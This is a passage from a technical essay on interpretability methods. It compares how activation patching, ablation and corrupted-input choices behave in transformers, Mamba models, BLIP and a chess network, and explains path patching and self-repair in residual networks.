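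Endy and colleagues defend their method partly by pointing out that it reproduces what knockout finds in transformers. This is weak support, because they are trying to find out whether Mamba works like a transformer. They also acknowledge that knockout cannot explain the role of the convolution or the gate, so the leak remains a problem. Strangely, in Mamba-1, cutting the last token's connection to itself in the last nine layers raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, however low it had been. The model already ranked that answer first on these prompts, so anything that made its output more extreme would have done the same.

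They also devised an intervention with no close equivalent in transformers, which removes channels of Mamba's state according to how quickly they forget. Removing the slowest third had almost the same effect as removing all the channels, while removing the fastest third had very little effect.

### A naming circuit without attention heads

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso studied indirect object identification in mamba-370m, which has 48 layers. They used prompts in which three people go somewhere and two of them give an object to the third, because they found that prompts with two names were too easy and gave misleading results. The model answered about 96 percent of the prompts correctly.

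Researchers needed to intervene at many points inside a Mamba block: its input, the main path before and after the convolution, the input to the state-space step, the recurrent state after each token, the gate path and the final output. To choose among these points, they needed a theory of what each one would isolate. For example, a corrupted value inserted before the convolution also corrupts the state-space step, so it disrupts both of the ways a block moves information between tokens.

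The researchers patched each layer's input and, in a separate test, set each layer's output to zero. Layers 0 and 39 stood out in both tests. To find out which layers moved information between tokens, the researchers fed corrupted values into the convolution in every layer, then restored one layer at a time, always choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90 percent. Every set of restored layers included layers 39 and 15. Layer 0 was missing from 82 percent of the sets, so it usually worked within single token positions. The first two tests alone would have made layers 0 and 39 look like similar bottlenecks.

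Inside layer 39, the recurrent state seemed to store each name one token late. Either an earlier layer had already moved the names, or layer 39's own convolution was moving them. To find out which, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso separately patched the parts of the convolution that read the current token, the previous token and the one before that. They found that the part that reads the previous token carried the name, so layer 39's convolution was shifting the names, though they don't know why.

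The researchers averaged the inputs to layer 39's state-space step for each name. Subtracting the current name's average and adding another name's changed the model's answer as intended more than 95 percent of the time. Two automatic tools for finding circuits also produced sparse graphs for Mamba, one of them by approximating the patching of connections between layers.

The procedure used on GPT-2 small also worked on Mamba, but it led to a different explanation. Wang and colleagues had described 26 attention heads with specific roles, whereas Ensign and Garriga-Alonso describe one important layer, layer 39, a shift by one token and a linear code for names. They call their circuit partial, and what the other layers contribute is still largely unknown.

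### Later work on parts that transformers lack

Mohan and colleagues used a different method, which breaks a model's weights into sparsely used pieces, and found a bottleneck at a similar depth. It was at layer 20 of 24 in Mamba-130M, layer 40 of 48 in Mamba-370M and layer 41 of 48 in Mamba-790M. In Mamba-370M, this is next to layer 39, which Ensign and Garriga-Alonso had identified, but the layers may not have similar roles. Removing layer 39 badly damaged the naming task, whereas removing layer 20 from Mamba-130M raised accuracy on Mohan and colleagues' test from 63.5 to 77 percent. Removing either of layer 20's neighbours lowered accuracy to about 33 percent.

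Mohan and colleagues also tested groups of activation dimensions that they call circuits. They measured sufficiency by copying a circuit's activations from one input into another, and necessity by setting them to zero. Circuits found with a sparse autoencoder scored 0.72 for necessity and 0.58 for sufficiency, while those found with probes scored 0.55 and 0.42. The researchers conclude that no single circuit is enough and that several work together. This is plausible in a network with many multiplicative gates, but the necessity and sufficiency scores are hard to compare because the two tests insert different kinds of value, and zeroing can do damage simply because zero is an unusual value.

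By one study's measures, circuits in Mamba and in a transformer had an activation similarity of 0.78 but a functional similarity of only 0.23. Components with similar activations may therefore do different things in the two architectures.

*Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) uses patching more convincingly, on Δ, which has no counterpart among a transformer's attention heads. Two large Mamba-2 models were given a name to look up, followed by a long phonebook. They often failed, even though the prompt specified which entry to remember before the phonebook began. Putting the word "target" before the right entry greatly improved their accuracy.

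Yarden and colleagues then copied the values of Δ for about ten tokens of the phone number from the run with the marker into the run without it. This raised accuracy almost to the level of the run with the marker, and the reverse patch lowered it to the level of the run without it. Multiplying the same values by a constant could bring accuracy close to 100 percent or close to zero. Probes showed that information about which entry was right emerged only gradually over the model's layers, and that Δ reflected it several layers later still. The storage mechanism worked, but the signal to use it often came too late. Because they patched in both directions, their evidence for Δ's role is stronger than a denoising result alone.

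In another experiment, changing Δ hardly mattered. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, studied why Mamba responds so strongly to tokens that mark boundaries, such as the start of a text. Mamba-2 groups its channels into "heads" that share one Δ, although these are not attention heads. The researchers used a probe to pick out the heads whose Δ responded most specifically to the start of a text. Changing Δ in those heads raised the model's prediction error by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing the heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3. (An increase of 1 nat means that the right token typically gets about 37 percent of its former probability.)

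Ablation also failed to identify a unique set of heads. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, a second set shared only 13 of 254 heads with the first, and removing it did at least as much damage. Both results are valid measurements, but neither supports calling either set *the* circuit. In Mamba-1, where the units are individual channels, the probe's selection matched the causal effects more closely. Jiang and Zhang suggest that sharing Δ makes each head serve several purposes.

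Researchers have also begun to study hybrid models, which combine attention with state-space or similar layers. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) cites Meyes and colleagues' neuroscience-inspired ablation study of 2019, so this line of research has reached hybrids too. Hybrids are useful for comparing architectures because both kinds of layer learn from the same data in the same model.

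### Which explanation predicted these results?

| Result in Mamba | If access is enough | If causal theory does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Patching the residual stream worked with little redesign | Expected | Expected |
| The linear formula for recalling facts worked about as well as in Pythia | Expected | No special reason to expect it |
| Rank-one editing moved as early as patching | Unexpected, because it needs more access | Compatible, though trial and error chose the matrix |
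| Attention knockout moved only in part | Unexpected, because every activation was available | Expected, since the component was missing but the question remained |
| Patching Δ revealed a new mechanism | Expected | Expected |
| Different sets of heads had equally large effects | No prediction | Compatible, because an effect need not be unique |
| Facts had an early site, as in transformers | No prediction | No prediction |

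Knockout is the best evidence for causal theory here. Although defenders of the access explanation can point out that Mamba stores no attention weight to overwrite, the more precise experiment would need only ordinary reading and overwriting. The difficulty is knowing which values to combine, and the definition of a path-specific effect specifies them.

This supports the logical claim more than the historical one. Sharma and colleagues cited path-specific effects elsewhere in their study, but they used an average for knockout. Endy and colleagues relied on the mathematical resemblance between Mamba and attention. Researchers found substitutes by analogy with transformers at least as often as by working from causal definitions.

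### Did the shared task produce the shared result?

Neither explanation predicts that Mamba and transformers will have the same early site. Sharma and colleagues suggest a third possibility, that learning to predict text from left to right produces this pattern in any architecture. A model that reads "Michael Jordan professionally played" cannot reliably identify the subject until it reaches "Jordan", so the end of the name is the first point where it can look up facts about him and use them to predict what follows.

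This conjecture explains a shared finding, but not why the method could be moved between architectures. However, if Mamba had spread each fact thinly over many positions, patching would still have measured the indirect effects correctly, but the map of these effects would have been almost flat. Researchers might then have reported that patching did not transfer. Some of the methods' apparent success may therefore come from the similarity of the tasks.

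Evidence from other models is mixed. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports the same two sites in every language model it tested, but these were transformers, so the result does not show that the pattern is independent of architecture. It also tested three LLaVA models, which add image input to a language model. These still produce text from left to right but did not use the early-layer MLPs that their underlying language models use to recall facts, so left-to-right prediction is not enough to produce early recall. The model may also have to recognise the subject early enough, which could be harder with a picture than with a name.

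The localised pattern is disputed. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) argues that recall in language models is spread over several places, not necessarily adjacent. An early site on an averaged map does not rule this out, because an average over 400 facts can look concentrated even if the model recalls individual facts through different sites.

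Besides processing text in the same direction, Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b were both trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text, and both have residual streams that can carry a subject's representation forward unchanged. Any of these shared features could contribute to the similarity. A better test would train several architectures on the same text, some to predict the next word and others to fill in blanks using the words on both sides. If Sharma and colleagues are right, the early site should depend on the task and not the architecture.

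## Why did corrupted inputs have to be redesigned?

The early site that Sharma and colleagues found in Mamba matched one that Kevin Meng and colleagues had reported in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). But the two teams corrupted their prompts differently. Sharma and colleagues replaced one subject with another, such as Jordan with Pelé, while Meng and colleagues kept the original words and added random noise to the numbers that represent them. Later experiments showed that this choice can change which components appear to matter.

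### An effect needs a contrast

A causal effect compares two values of a variable, but the theory doesn't specify the alternative value, so the researcher must choose it. A 20-milligram dose of a drug may have a large effect compared with no dose and almost none compared with 15 milligrams. Joshi and colleagues likewise define a counterfactual query relative to a named alternative value. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) traces this way of thinking about causes from David Hume through Lewis to Pearl.

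In activation patching, the corrupted input supplies the alternative to the original input. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, uses the prompt "The number of a's in apple is", for which the right answer is 1, and corrupts it in three ways.

| Corrupted prompt | Right answer | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| The number of a's in ada is | 2 | How the model handles the word |
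| The number of p's in apple is | 2 | How the model handles the letter it has to count |
| The number of p's in ada is | 0 | Both |

The first two versions both change the right answer from 1 to 2, so their outputs alone would not show that they test different things. Suppose a component stores only the letter to count. Its activation is the same in the clean run and the "ada" run, so patching it into the "ada" run does nothing. Patching it could restore the answer in the "p's in apple" run, where the letter differs.

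Other researchers design their experiments around this dependence. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, swaps either the symbol that labels the correct answer or the answer's content. It treats the corrupted prompt as essentially defining the task. For the same reason, *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, specifies which corrupted input to use with each example.

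### From noise to matched prompts

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Meng and colleagues added Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a bell curve) to the embeddings of the prompt's subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower". The noise had three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, and it made the right answer much less likely. This method is convenient because it needs only one prompt.

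In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared adding noise with replacing key words with similar ones of the same token length, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". They first tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of prompts, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the subject's last token. Noise produced a clear peak in the effects around layer 16, which was hardly visible with replacement. The peak was two to five times as high with noise, depending on how many layers they restored together. Meng and colleagues had relied on this kind of peak when they argued that middle MLP layers recall facts.

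The second test was the naming task in GPT-2 small. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the repeated name in 500 prompts, patched one attention head at a time, and counted a head as found if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. With probability as the metric, replacement found three of the four heads that steer the model away from the repeated name, while noise found two. Noise found one of the two main heads that detect the repetition, while replacement found neither. Noise also made another head look harmful, although earlier evidence shows that this head helps.

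To investigate the difference, Zhang and Nanda looked at the heads that copy a name into the output. On clean prompts, these heads gave the correct name an average of 0.58 of their attention. Replacement switched the roles of the two names and preserved this pattern, but noise split the attention between them, 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the heads that normally direct the copying brought the normalised logit difference, where 1 is full recovery, back to 1.04 after replacement but only to 0.49 after noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing information, because noisy embeddings never occurred in training, but they describe this evidence as tentative.

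They recommend replacement whenever possible, and noise when no similar word of the right length exists. But they don't claim that findings from noise are false. In some arithmetic tasks, replacement gave the sharper peak. They tested only language models that predict text from left to right, with up to 6 billion parameters, and only by denoising.

Researchers who replace words must still choose which ones to replace. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the repeated name, their tests missed most of the three main heads that copy the name. When they corrupted the first mention of each name instead, almost every version of the test found all three. The corruption also affects which metrics work. Replacing all the names with unrelated ones lowered the probability of the original answer to 0.0005. Patching could hardly lower it further, so probability could no longer be used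 to find heads that make the right answer less likely, but the logit difference still could.

Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that researchers had not used noise much recently, and that its success depends heavily on its strength, since with slightly less noise the model can still answer correctly. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) still uses noise. It averages its results over ten draws and limits extreme scores, because in some conditions the noise barely changed the output, leaving a denominator close to zero.

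Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) added a second contrast in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. They studied a model that switches from English to French after three Latin words. They corrupted these words with noise, but also tested the same nine tokens in random order. With the real trigger, individual heads in the early layers had effects of up to about 3 percent. With the scrambled tokens, the effects were close to zero, so these heads depend on the order of the tokens as well as their presence, which noise alone could not have shown.

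Noise also makes it harder to explain why Mamba and transformers share an early site. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that generate text by filling in hidden words, using the context on both sides. It reports an early site at the subject's last token in all four models it compares, though the peak is weaker in the diffusion models. This is some evidence that left-to-right prediction doesn't produce the early site. But the study corrupted its prompts with noise, which had exaggerated the peak at this site in GPT-2 XL compared with replacing the subject. The experiment would be worth repeating with matched subjects.

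Matched subjects are available for many facts. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) takes pairs such as "Rome is the capital of" and "Paris is the capital of" from Meng and colleagues' collection of facts. It also lists the same possible answers in both prompts so that the model's next word will differ meaningfully.

### The same choice in ablation

Ablation contrasts a component's original value with a replacement. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can harm a model's performance. Deletion removes information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or may conflict with what other components carry. Li and Janson argue that only deletion shows how important the component was, so their method,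 optimal ablation, searches for the constant replacement that does the least damage.

The damage we measure can depend heavily on the replacement value. Suppose a network computes y = m², where m is 0 for half of the inputs and 2 for the other half, so the normal outputs are 0 and 4. Setting m to 0 gives an average squared error of 8, and so does using the value from a randomly chosen input. Setting m to its average, 1, gives 5. The best constant is the square root of 2, which makes the output 2 every time and gives an error of 4. All four methods remove all the information m carried about the input, so Li and Janson would attribute any error above 4 to spoofing.

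They compared these methods on the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the naming task. They also compared each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from matched prompts, which had the same wording but different names.

| Replacement value | Damage from the best constant, as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
|---|---|---|
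| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Value from a random input | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Average | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Best constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, a better constant would have avoided almost nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing. The best constant also gave the ranking closest to the one from matched prompts, without requiring anyone to write those prompts.

The replacement value can also change how good a whole circuit looks. When Li and Janson replaced everything outside the circuit with optimised constants, the best naming circuit had 29 percent less error than the circuit of the same size that researchers had found by hand. With the other methods they tested, even smaller circuits had 84 to 85 percent less error than the hand-found one. The hand-found circuit therefore looks close to the best possible with optimised constants, but poor with the other replacement values.

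Li and Janson then returned to factual recall in GPT-2 XL and replaced the subject's embeddings with an optimised constant instead of adding noise. For groups of five attention layers at the prompt's last token, the highest effect rose from 20.2 to 42.6 percent. Around layers 15 to 23, the average effect fell from 7.0 to 1.7 percent. They trained the constants to make restoration work as well as possible, which explains part of the higher peak but not the lower values elsewhere. More precise localisation is not necessarily more accurate, and nobody has an independent record of where GPT-2 XL stores facts to check it against.

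Averages and random inputs also depend on a choice of inputs. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that these replacements delete only the information that varies across the inputs used. An average over naming prompts, for instance, keeps whatever those prompts have in common, while an average over ordinary text does not. Setting activations to zero requires no choice of inputs, but *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that it was more destructive than averaging, so a reduced model needed more components to keep performing well.

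Sometimes the replacement value hardly matters. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) damages a model's weights instead of its activations. Replacing the weights with their overall average had almost the same effect as replacing them with zero, because the average was very close to zero.

### Pictures that differ in one respect

Researchers first extended the use of noise from words to pictures. In *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) studied BLIP, a transformer-based model that answers questions about images. They added noise to all 577 embeddings that BLIP uses to represent each picture. They asked it questions about colour, which it answered correctly about 80 percent of the time.

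Palit and colleagues tried noise strengths from 0.1 to 30 and settled on 5, because restoring the answer was trivial with weak noise and impossible with strong noise. Only the last of BLIP's 12 question-processing layers and the last three of its answer-producing layers had a large effect. They suggested that BLIP might process the picture and the question separately until the end, or that the final layers might override the earlier ones.

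Alternatively, the noise may have produced this pattern. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) replaced noise with pairs of pictures that differ in one meaningful respect, such as whether a puppy or a goat is lying on grass. The model had to choose between two answers, only one of which matched the clean picture. In BLIP, these pairs showed that MLPs in the middle layers were important, while noise on the same pictures highlighted only the last layer.

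Golovanevsky and colleagues treat the middle-layer result as more reliable partly because studies of language models also found middle layers important. This is weak support, since a model that handles pictures might work differently. Their test with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, is more convincing. They used it to edit pictures, for example by moving a seated man from sand to a chair, and pairs made this way gave results very similar to those from pairs of existing pictures. The two kinds of pair have different flaws, since existing pictures can differ in their backgrounds and generated ones can contain mistakes such as extra fingers.

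Which heads mattered in BLIP also depended on whether the researchers corrupted the picture or the question. Of three heads with consistently large effects, one mattered in both cases, one only when the picture was corrupted and one only when the question was. A study that used only one type of corruption would have missed one of the three.

A single meaningful change is less obvious for some inputs. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), which studies a model that makes predictions from tables of data, uses noise of adjustable strength.

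### Chess positions that only a strong player would distinguish

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether a network considers future moves or relies on quick rules. They studied the part of the chess program Leela Chess Zero that chooses a move from a single position. This part is a transformer that treats the 64 squares much as a language model treats tokens. A large change to the board would alter many activations for reasons unrelated to planning, so they needed small changes that matter mainly to a player who looks ahead.

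For each position, they generated a few hundred altered boards by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving another piece to an empty square, and they discarded illegal results. They then kept a board only if it met three conditions:

- Leela gave the previously best move a probability below 10 percent.
- A much smaller, weaker network did not lower its log odds for that move by more than 0.2.
- The change did not make the position much better for the player to move.

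The corrupted input was whichever remaining board changed the weaker network's choice of moves the least. Its contrast with the original board therefore targets what Leela detects and the weaker network does not.

Jenner and colleagues tested 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and the weaker network did not, patching corrupted activations into the clean run one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the player's second move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Apart from that square, the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most influential square lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55. They conclude that Leela looks ahead in some positions but don't claim that it does so in every position.

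The altered boards caused a further problem because Leela normally also receives the game's previous positions, and an altered board has none. Jenner and colleagues tried blank histories, copies of the current position and invented games. These usually made little difference to the output but occasionally changed it a lot. They therefore changed the network itself, retraining Leela to play equally well without a history.

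Later researchers handled the history differently. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) creates some of its altered positions by replacing moves earlier in the game. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) keeps the altered boards but repeats the test, once with the current position copied into every place in the history and once with a network that ignores history.

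### Inputs of different lengths

Patching one position at a time requires each token in one prompt to correspond to the token at the same position in the other. Adding or removing a token breaks this correspondence for every later token. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) examines how language models recover from damaged text. It uses patching for replaced and misspelled words, but not for missing words or added distractions, because these change the number of tokens.

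One solution is to write inputs that match in token count. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, studied what language models do when a program's code contradicts its comments or names. They wrote 45 sets of three short Python programs. In each set, one version was consistent, one had a changed description, such as "odd" instead of "even", and one had changed code. Every change had to take up the same number of tokens in all four models they tested. Patching consistently showed that the changed words mattered in early layers, a few intermediate tokens in middle layers, and the end of the prompt in late layers. The method is precise, but the token requirement limits which contrasts researchers can use.

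Differences in length also cause problems when researchers average over many examples. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) note in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that automatic tools usually ignore position and add up a connection's effects across the whole prompt. A large positive effect at one token can then cancel a large negative effect at another. In GPT-2 small's naming task, allowing this cancellation changed 17.1 percent of the connections ranked in the top 1 percent, compared with only 3.9 percent when the same ranking was repeated on different subsets of the data.

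Haklay and colleagues instead divide each prompt into labelled spans, add up the effects within each span, and average over examples. In sentences about how long something lasted, for example, "war" and "Black Plague" are both labelled as the subject, even though they have different numbers of words. The resulting circuits reproduced the model's behaviour with a better trade-off between size and accuracy than circuits that ignored position. The method still requires deciding which spans correspond across prompts, but they found that a language model could label them about as well as people could.

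A program can also compare inputs of unequal length without solving this problem. *reward-lens* (2026) is a software library for reward models, which score other models' answers. It uses a preferred answer and a rejected one as the clean and corrupted inputs. If their lengths differ, it copies activations only at the positions both answers have. The twentieth token of one answer may be unrelated to the twentieth token of the other, so the measured effect can be hard to interpret.

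Open-ended answers may have no natural opposite. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Alan Sun (2025) pads the prompt with blank tokens until it is as long as the model's response, then patches activations from this padded run into a run on the response. This compares writing the response with writing nothing. Sun and colleagues point out that changing an instruction may change the task itself, which is one reason weight patching compares two models instead of two inputs.

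### Full access and an unfinished question

The researchers who redesigned these inputs could already read and overwrite the activations. Noise and matched pictures gave different maps of BLIP, even though both experiments had the same access to it. Access alone is therefore not enough to produce an interpretable result. Defenders of the access explanation could count well-matched inputs as a kind of access, but this would weaken the explanation, just as counting the matched models that weight patching needs would.

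Causal theory explains why two corruptions can give different results without either measurement being wrong, since they estimate different effects. It also shows that noise doesn't specify an alternative answer. Researchers can replace the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum to study why the model answers "Paris" rather than "Rome", but adding noise gives them only "Paris". To calculate a logit difference for noise, Zhang and Nanda had to take "Rome" from the replacement prompt.

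But causal theory does not favour replacement over noise. Overwriting an activation meets Woodward's four conditions with either kind of corruption, and both give a well-defined indirect effect. Researchers had other reasons for their choices. Zhang and Nanda wanted inputs that resembled the model's training data, Li and Janson wanted to minimise prediction error, and Jenner and colleagues used a weaker chess network as a filter. These choices support the logical claim that the causal question makes sense for any network, but they are little evidence that researchers derived their methods from causal theory.

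Most of the redesign depended on the type of input rather than the architecture. BLIP and this version of Leela are transformers but needed new kinds of corruption, while Mamba could use the same name swaps as a transformer. The definition of an indirect effect applies to all of them partly because it doesn't specify which inputs to compare, so someone who knows which differences are meaningful has to choose the comparison for each new kind of input.

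## What did residual streams change?

The choice of corrupted input decides what an experiment compares. The architecture decides how much of the network an intervention leaves untouched, and residual streams changed this considerably. In a strictly sequential network, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. A residual network adds a skip connection, which carries a layer's input past the layer and adds it to the result:

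output = input + f(input)

Here f is the layer's computation. If a researcher sets its output to zero, the input still reaches the next layer unchanged. So every layer has a bypass, as does every neuron or attention head inside it.

### The same deletion in two networks

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted layers from two trained convolutional networks that sort small images into ten categories. One was a 15-layer version of VGG without skip connections. The other was a residual network with 110 layers and 54 blocks, each bypassed by a skip connection. Deleting any one layer reduced VGG's accuracy to chance. Deleting a block from the residual network made no noticeable difference, except that accuracy fell modestly when the block was one of the few that reduce the image's resolution. Veit and colleagues had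 not trained the network to cope with missing layers.

In both networks, deleting a layer meant passing its input on unchanged to the next layer. The next layer in the residual network had always received that input as part of a sum, whereas the next layer in VGG had never received it. Both experiments produce an almost flat map of importance, because every layer appears indispensable in VGG and hardly any layer does in the residual network. Neither map therefore helps much in working out which layers do what.

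Veit and colleagues explain the difference by writing out the sum. With two blocks, the output is

y = x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x))

In a residual network, information can go through each block or around it, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths from input to output. Deleting one block removes half of these paths, whereas deleting a layer from VGG removes its only path. Deleting 10 of the 54 blocks leaves about a thousandth of the paths, yet the error rate stayed around 20 percent. Reordering blocks also raised the error smoothly. Veit and colleagues conclude that the paths do not depend strongly on one another and behave like an ensemble, a group of models whose outputs are averaged.

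Counting paths is only part of an explanation because the paths are not separate models. In the formula, f₂ receives the sum of x and f₁(x). If f₂ is nonlinear, f₁'s contribution depends on what arrives over the skip connection, and deleting one block at a time cannot measure that dependence.

Language models also tolerate the deletion of layers. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso repeatedly removed the Mamba layer whose removal did the least harm, and could remove about half of the layers with little loss of accuracy on the naming task. They found the same robustness in GPT-2 small.

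### An edge between any two layers

The residual stream also made a new intervention possible. A layer's input is the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers, so each earlier output is a separate term in a sum. A researcher can change one term for one receiving layer and leave everything else alone. To patch the edge from layer i to a later layer j, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso use

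patched input of j = input of j − output of i + corrupted output of i

Suppose that in the clean run, layer 5 adds 4 to a number in the stream, and that number is 10 when it reaches layer 20. In the corrupted run, layer 5 adds 1 instead. The researcher gives layer 20 the value 10 − 4 + 1 = 7. The program has to make this change in a copy of the stream, because overwriting the original would also pass the change to every later layer.

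Their 48-layer Mamba model has 1,128 such edges between layers. Testing each edge exactly takes a separate run, so they also used gradients to estimate all the effects at once. The formula works equally well in a transformer because it requires only addition. In a network like VGG, layer 5 can influence layer 20 only through the 14 layers between them, so layer 20's input has no separate layer 5 term to subtract. Edge patching, like the tuned lens, therefore moved to Mamba partly because Mamba and the transformer both have residual streams.

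### From edges to paths

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in their study of GPT-2 small's naming task. They patched each head only along chosen routes and held the other attention heads fixed. Working backwards from the output, they found three heads in layers 9 and 10 that pushed the output strongly towards the right name without acting through any other head. They called these heads "name movers" because they copy names into the output. Patching the routes into the name movers led to four "S-inhibition" heads in layers 7 and 8, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Another round of patching led to heads that detect the repetition.

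Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Their example is a network with two layers:

y = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times in the output x + f₀(x) + f₁(x + f₀(x)), once for each path, so a researcher can treat the four as separate inputs and corrupt only one. Suppose f₀ doubles its input, f₁ squares its input, the clean x is 1 and the corrupted x is 0. The clean output is 1 + 2 + 9 = 12. Corrupting only the x that goes through f₀ and then f₁ gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, a loss of 8. Corrupting x on both paths through f₀ gives 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, a loss of 10. The additional loss of 2 comes from the path that runs directly from f₀ to the output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues identify this calculation as a deterministic version of Pearl's path-specific effect.

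Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test a standard account of how small transformers repeat earlier text. If a passage mentions Nathan and a later word begins with "N", the model predicts "athan". According to the account, a first-layer head labels each token with the token before it, and an "induction" head in the next layer uses those labels to find what followed "N" last time. They kept only the paths that this account requires and corrupted the other paths into the induction heads. On a scale where 0 percent means no better than ignoring the induction heads and 100 percent means matching the model's error on every example, the account scored 28.2 percent. The score rose to 48.6 percent when the induction heads could also receive information about a token through other first-layer heads, so earlier researchers had identified heads that matter but missed many of the routes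 between them.

### When later layers make up for the loss

A bypass also lets later layers compensate for an ablation. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names fell by only 5 percent, because backup heads took over. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads resulted from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them.

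In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. For 1,209 factual prompts, they compared two measures of each layer's importance: its direct contribution, which they found by converting its output into logits, and the loss when they ablated it. They expected ablation to do at least as much damage as losing the direct contribution, because ablation also removes information that later layers need, but for most prompts and layers it did less.

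A later attention layer sometimes reduced the damage by contributing more, and late MLP layers reduced it by suppressing the most likely word less than they normally do. These changes were strongest in the middle layers, where they made up for about 70 percent of the loss. Because this self-repair occurred without dropout, dropout is not necessary for it, though it could still contribute in GPT-2.

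Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head directly adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in every family, but its size varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

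Some of this repair comes from normalisation and requires no response from later heads or neurons. Just before producing the logits, the network divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Ablating a head often makes the stream smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions to the logits grow. Suppose the right word's logit is 10, the head supplied 0.5 of that, and the smaller divisor scales up the rest by 2 percent. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a loss of 0.31 instead of 0.5.

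Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30 percent of a head's direct contribution, but they treat the figure as a rough guide. The replacement value also matters. On the tokens where one head contributed most, normalisation had a compensating effect 91 percent of the time when they inserted an activation from other text, and every time when they inserted zeros.

Erasure is another source of self-repair. If one component adds x to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7x in response, ablating the first removes both contributions and lowers the logit by only 0.3x. The drop is smaller than x because the later component stops subtracting, not because it takes over the first component's function.

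Layers also cancel part of each other's output when nothing is ablated, as Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. They compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the stream using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven transformer families, it averaged about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4. To check that the second layer was responding to the first, they varied the first layer's contribution to the second layer's input from zero to twice its normal size, and the cancellation grew roughly in proportion. When they removed the contribution entirely, the second layer often added a vector in the same direction as the missing one, most strongly in early layers.

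An ablation in these models therefore removes both a contribution and the correction that would have followed it. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so the pattern cannot explain GPT-2's backup heads. It is still unknown whether state-space models learn it.

Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head that has a large direct contribution, but whose ablation changes nothing, is irrelevant or is important but replaceable. Causal theory doesn't determine which description is right, but it explains how both measurements can be correct. The direct contribution is the head's effect when all later components are held at their normal values, while ablation lets those components change in response. McGrath and colleagues define both quantities with Pearl's do-operator.

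### What noising measures

Self-repair separates a component's direct contribution from the result of ablating it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied a different gap, between noising and denoising. The toy network shows how it arises if the last line also multiplies the two components:

m = x
b = x
y = 2m + b + 3mb

Here m is the component under study, and b is whatever goes around it. There are four possible runs.

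| Run | m | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Noising m | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Denoising m | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Denoising raises y from 0 to 2, so the pure indirect effect is 2. Noising lowers y from 6 to 1, so the natural indirect effect is 5. The researcher changes m by the same amount each time, but the term 3mb counts only when b is 1, as it is during noising. The interaction effect is the difference between the two results:

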